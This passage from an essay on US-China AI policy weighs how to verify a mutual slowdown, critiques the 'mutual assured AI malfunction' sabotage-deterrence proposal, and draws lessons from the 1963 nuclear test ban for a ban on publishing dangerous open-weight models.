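How much cheating matters depends on how long it takes to detect. Suppose both countries agree to progress at half their usual pace and one secretly carries on as before. It gains half a month for every month it goes undetected, so after six months it has gained three. If China were the one cheating, that would erase the whole American lead by the shortest recent estimate, but less than half of it by the longest. A hidden project would probably gain less, because it would have fewer chips and couldn't recruit openly. Inspectors would therefore only need to catch large violations, and to do so within a few months. Current methods might be enough to do this at a very large data centre,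 but not across a network of small ones or for chips that nobody has counted.

China has its own reason to refuse, since slowing both countries equally would keep it in second place. Amodei wants Washington to negotiate with Beijing while keeping its chip controls, which would require China to accept both second place and limited access to chips. Washington could offer China some chips in return for inspections, as long as the chips reported their location and use. The United States couldn't take the chips back if the agreement collapsed, so any such trade would have to start with a small number.

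Even good inspections would help only if both governments thought an uncontrolled race more dangerous than coming second, as in a stag hunt.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states rely on threats instead of trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They base their idea, "mutual assured AI malfunction", on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack power supplies or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. A state that expects this has less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, and want them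 to make it more stable by agreeing on escalation steps and building data centres far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the most important point, which is whether states can recognise the threat. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody knows which training run, if any, would give its owner lasting dominance. A rival might attack a harmless project, or miss the dangerous one because the decisive progress came from AI agents doing research on ordinary-looking servers.

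Suppose a state considers a rival's dominance exactly as bad as a war. Sabotaging the rival's AI project then makes sense only if the chance that the project would bring dominance, multiplied by the chance that the attack would stop it, exceeds the added chance of war. If the project has a 20% chance of bringing dominance and the attack has a 50% chance of stopping it, the state should attack only if doing so adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk of war. A cyberattack might meet that condition, but bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia almost certainly wouldn't.

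Sabotage may not stop a project for long. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later expanded its uranium enrichment. An AI developer with copies of its weights in several places could recover sooner.

Defenders of the idea can reply that deterrence does not require certainty, since even a modest chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars might make a government more careful. The threat also requires no treaty, and a frightened state may turn to sabotage whether or not anyone has recommended it. These are good reasons for the two governments to discuss in advance which actions would alarm them most, but much weaker reasons to depend on sabotage. Relying on sabotage would reward each side for hiding its best work, which would make a verified limit harder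 to reach. It would also conflict with protecting laboratories from theft, because the defences that stop spies from copying a model also stop them from seeing or disrupting it.

### How rivals agreed in 1963

Some American officials and commentators have compared the new incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline came just before the first major limit on nuclear testing, which makes the comparison stronger.

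The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over a nuclear test ban since 1958. They couldn't agree about underground tests, which instruments of the time could not always tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered two or three. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then brought the two countries close to war, while urgent messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up the hotline. In July the three governments dropped underground tests from the negotiations and, in less than two weeks, agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

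Fear after the crisis and public anger about radioactive fallout helped, but a deal became possible once the two sides agreed to ban only tests that each could detect from its own territory. An atmospheric test scatters debris that aircraft can collect far from the site. Both superpowers also gave up little by accepting the ban, because they had just finished large series of atmospheric tests and could continue testing underground.

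The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The ban greatly reduced fallout but didn't stop the arms race.

The closest equivalent in AI is a published model. Each government can download the other country's open-weight models and test them without entering a laboratory, so the two could agree to ban publishing the weights of models above a certain level of hacking or biological ability. Any violation would be public. China would give up more than the United States, because its companies lead in open-weight models, but both countries have hospitals and power grids that criminals could attack with such a model. As with underground testing, companies could keep building more powerful models in private, so the agreement would not slow them down.
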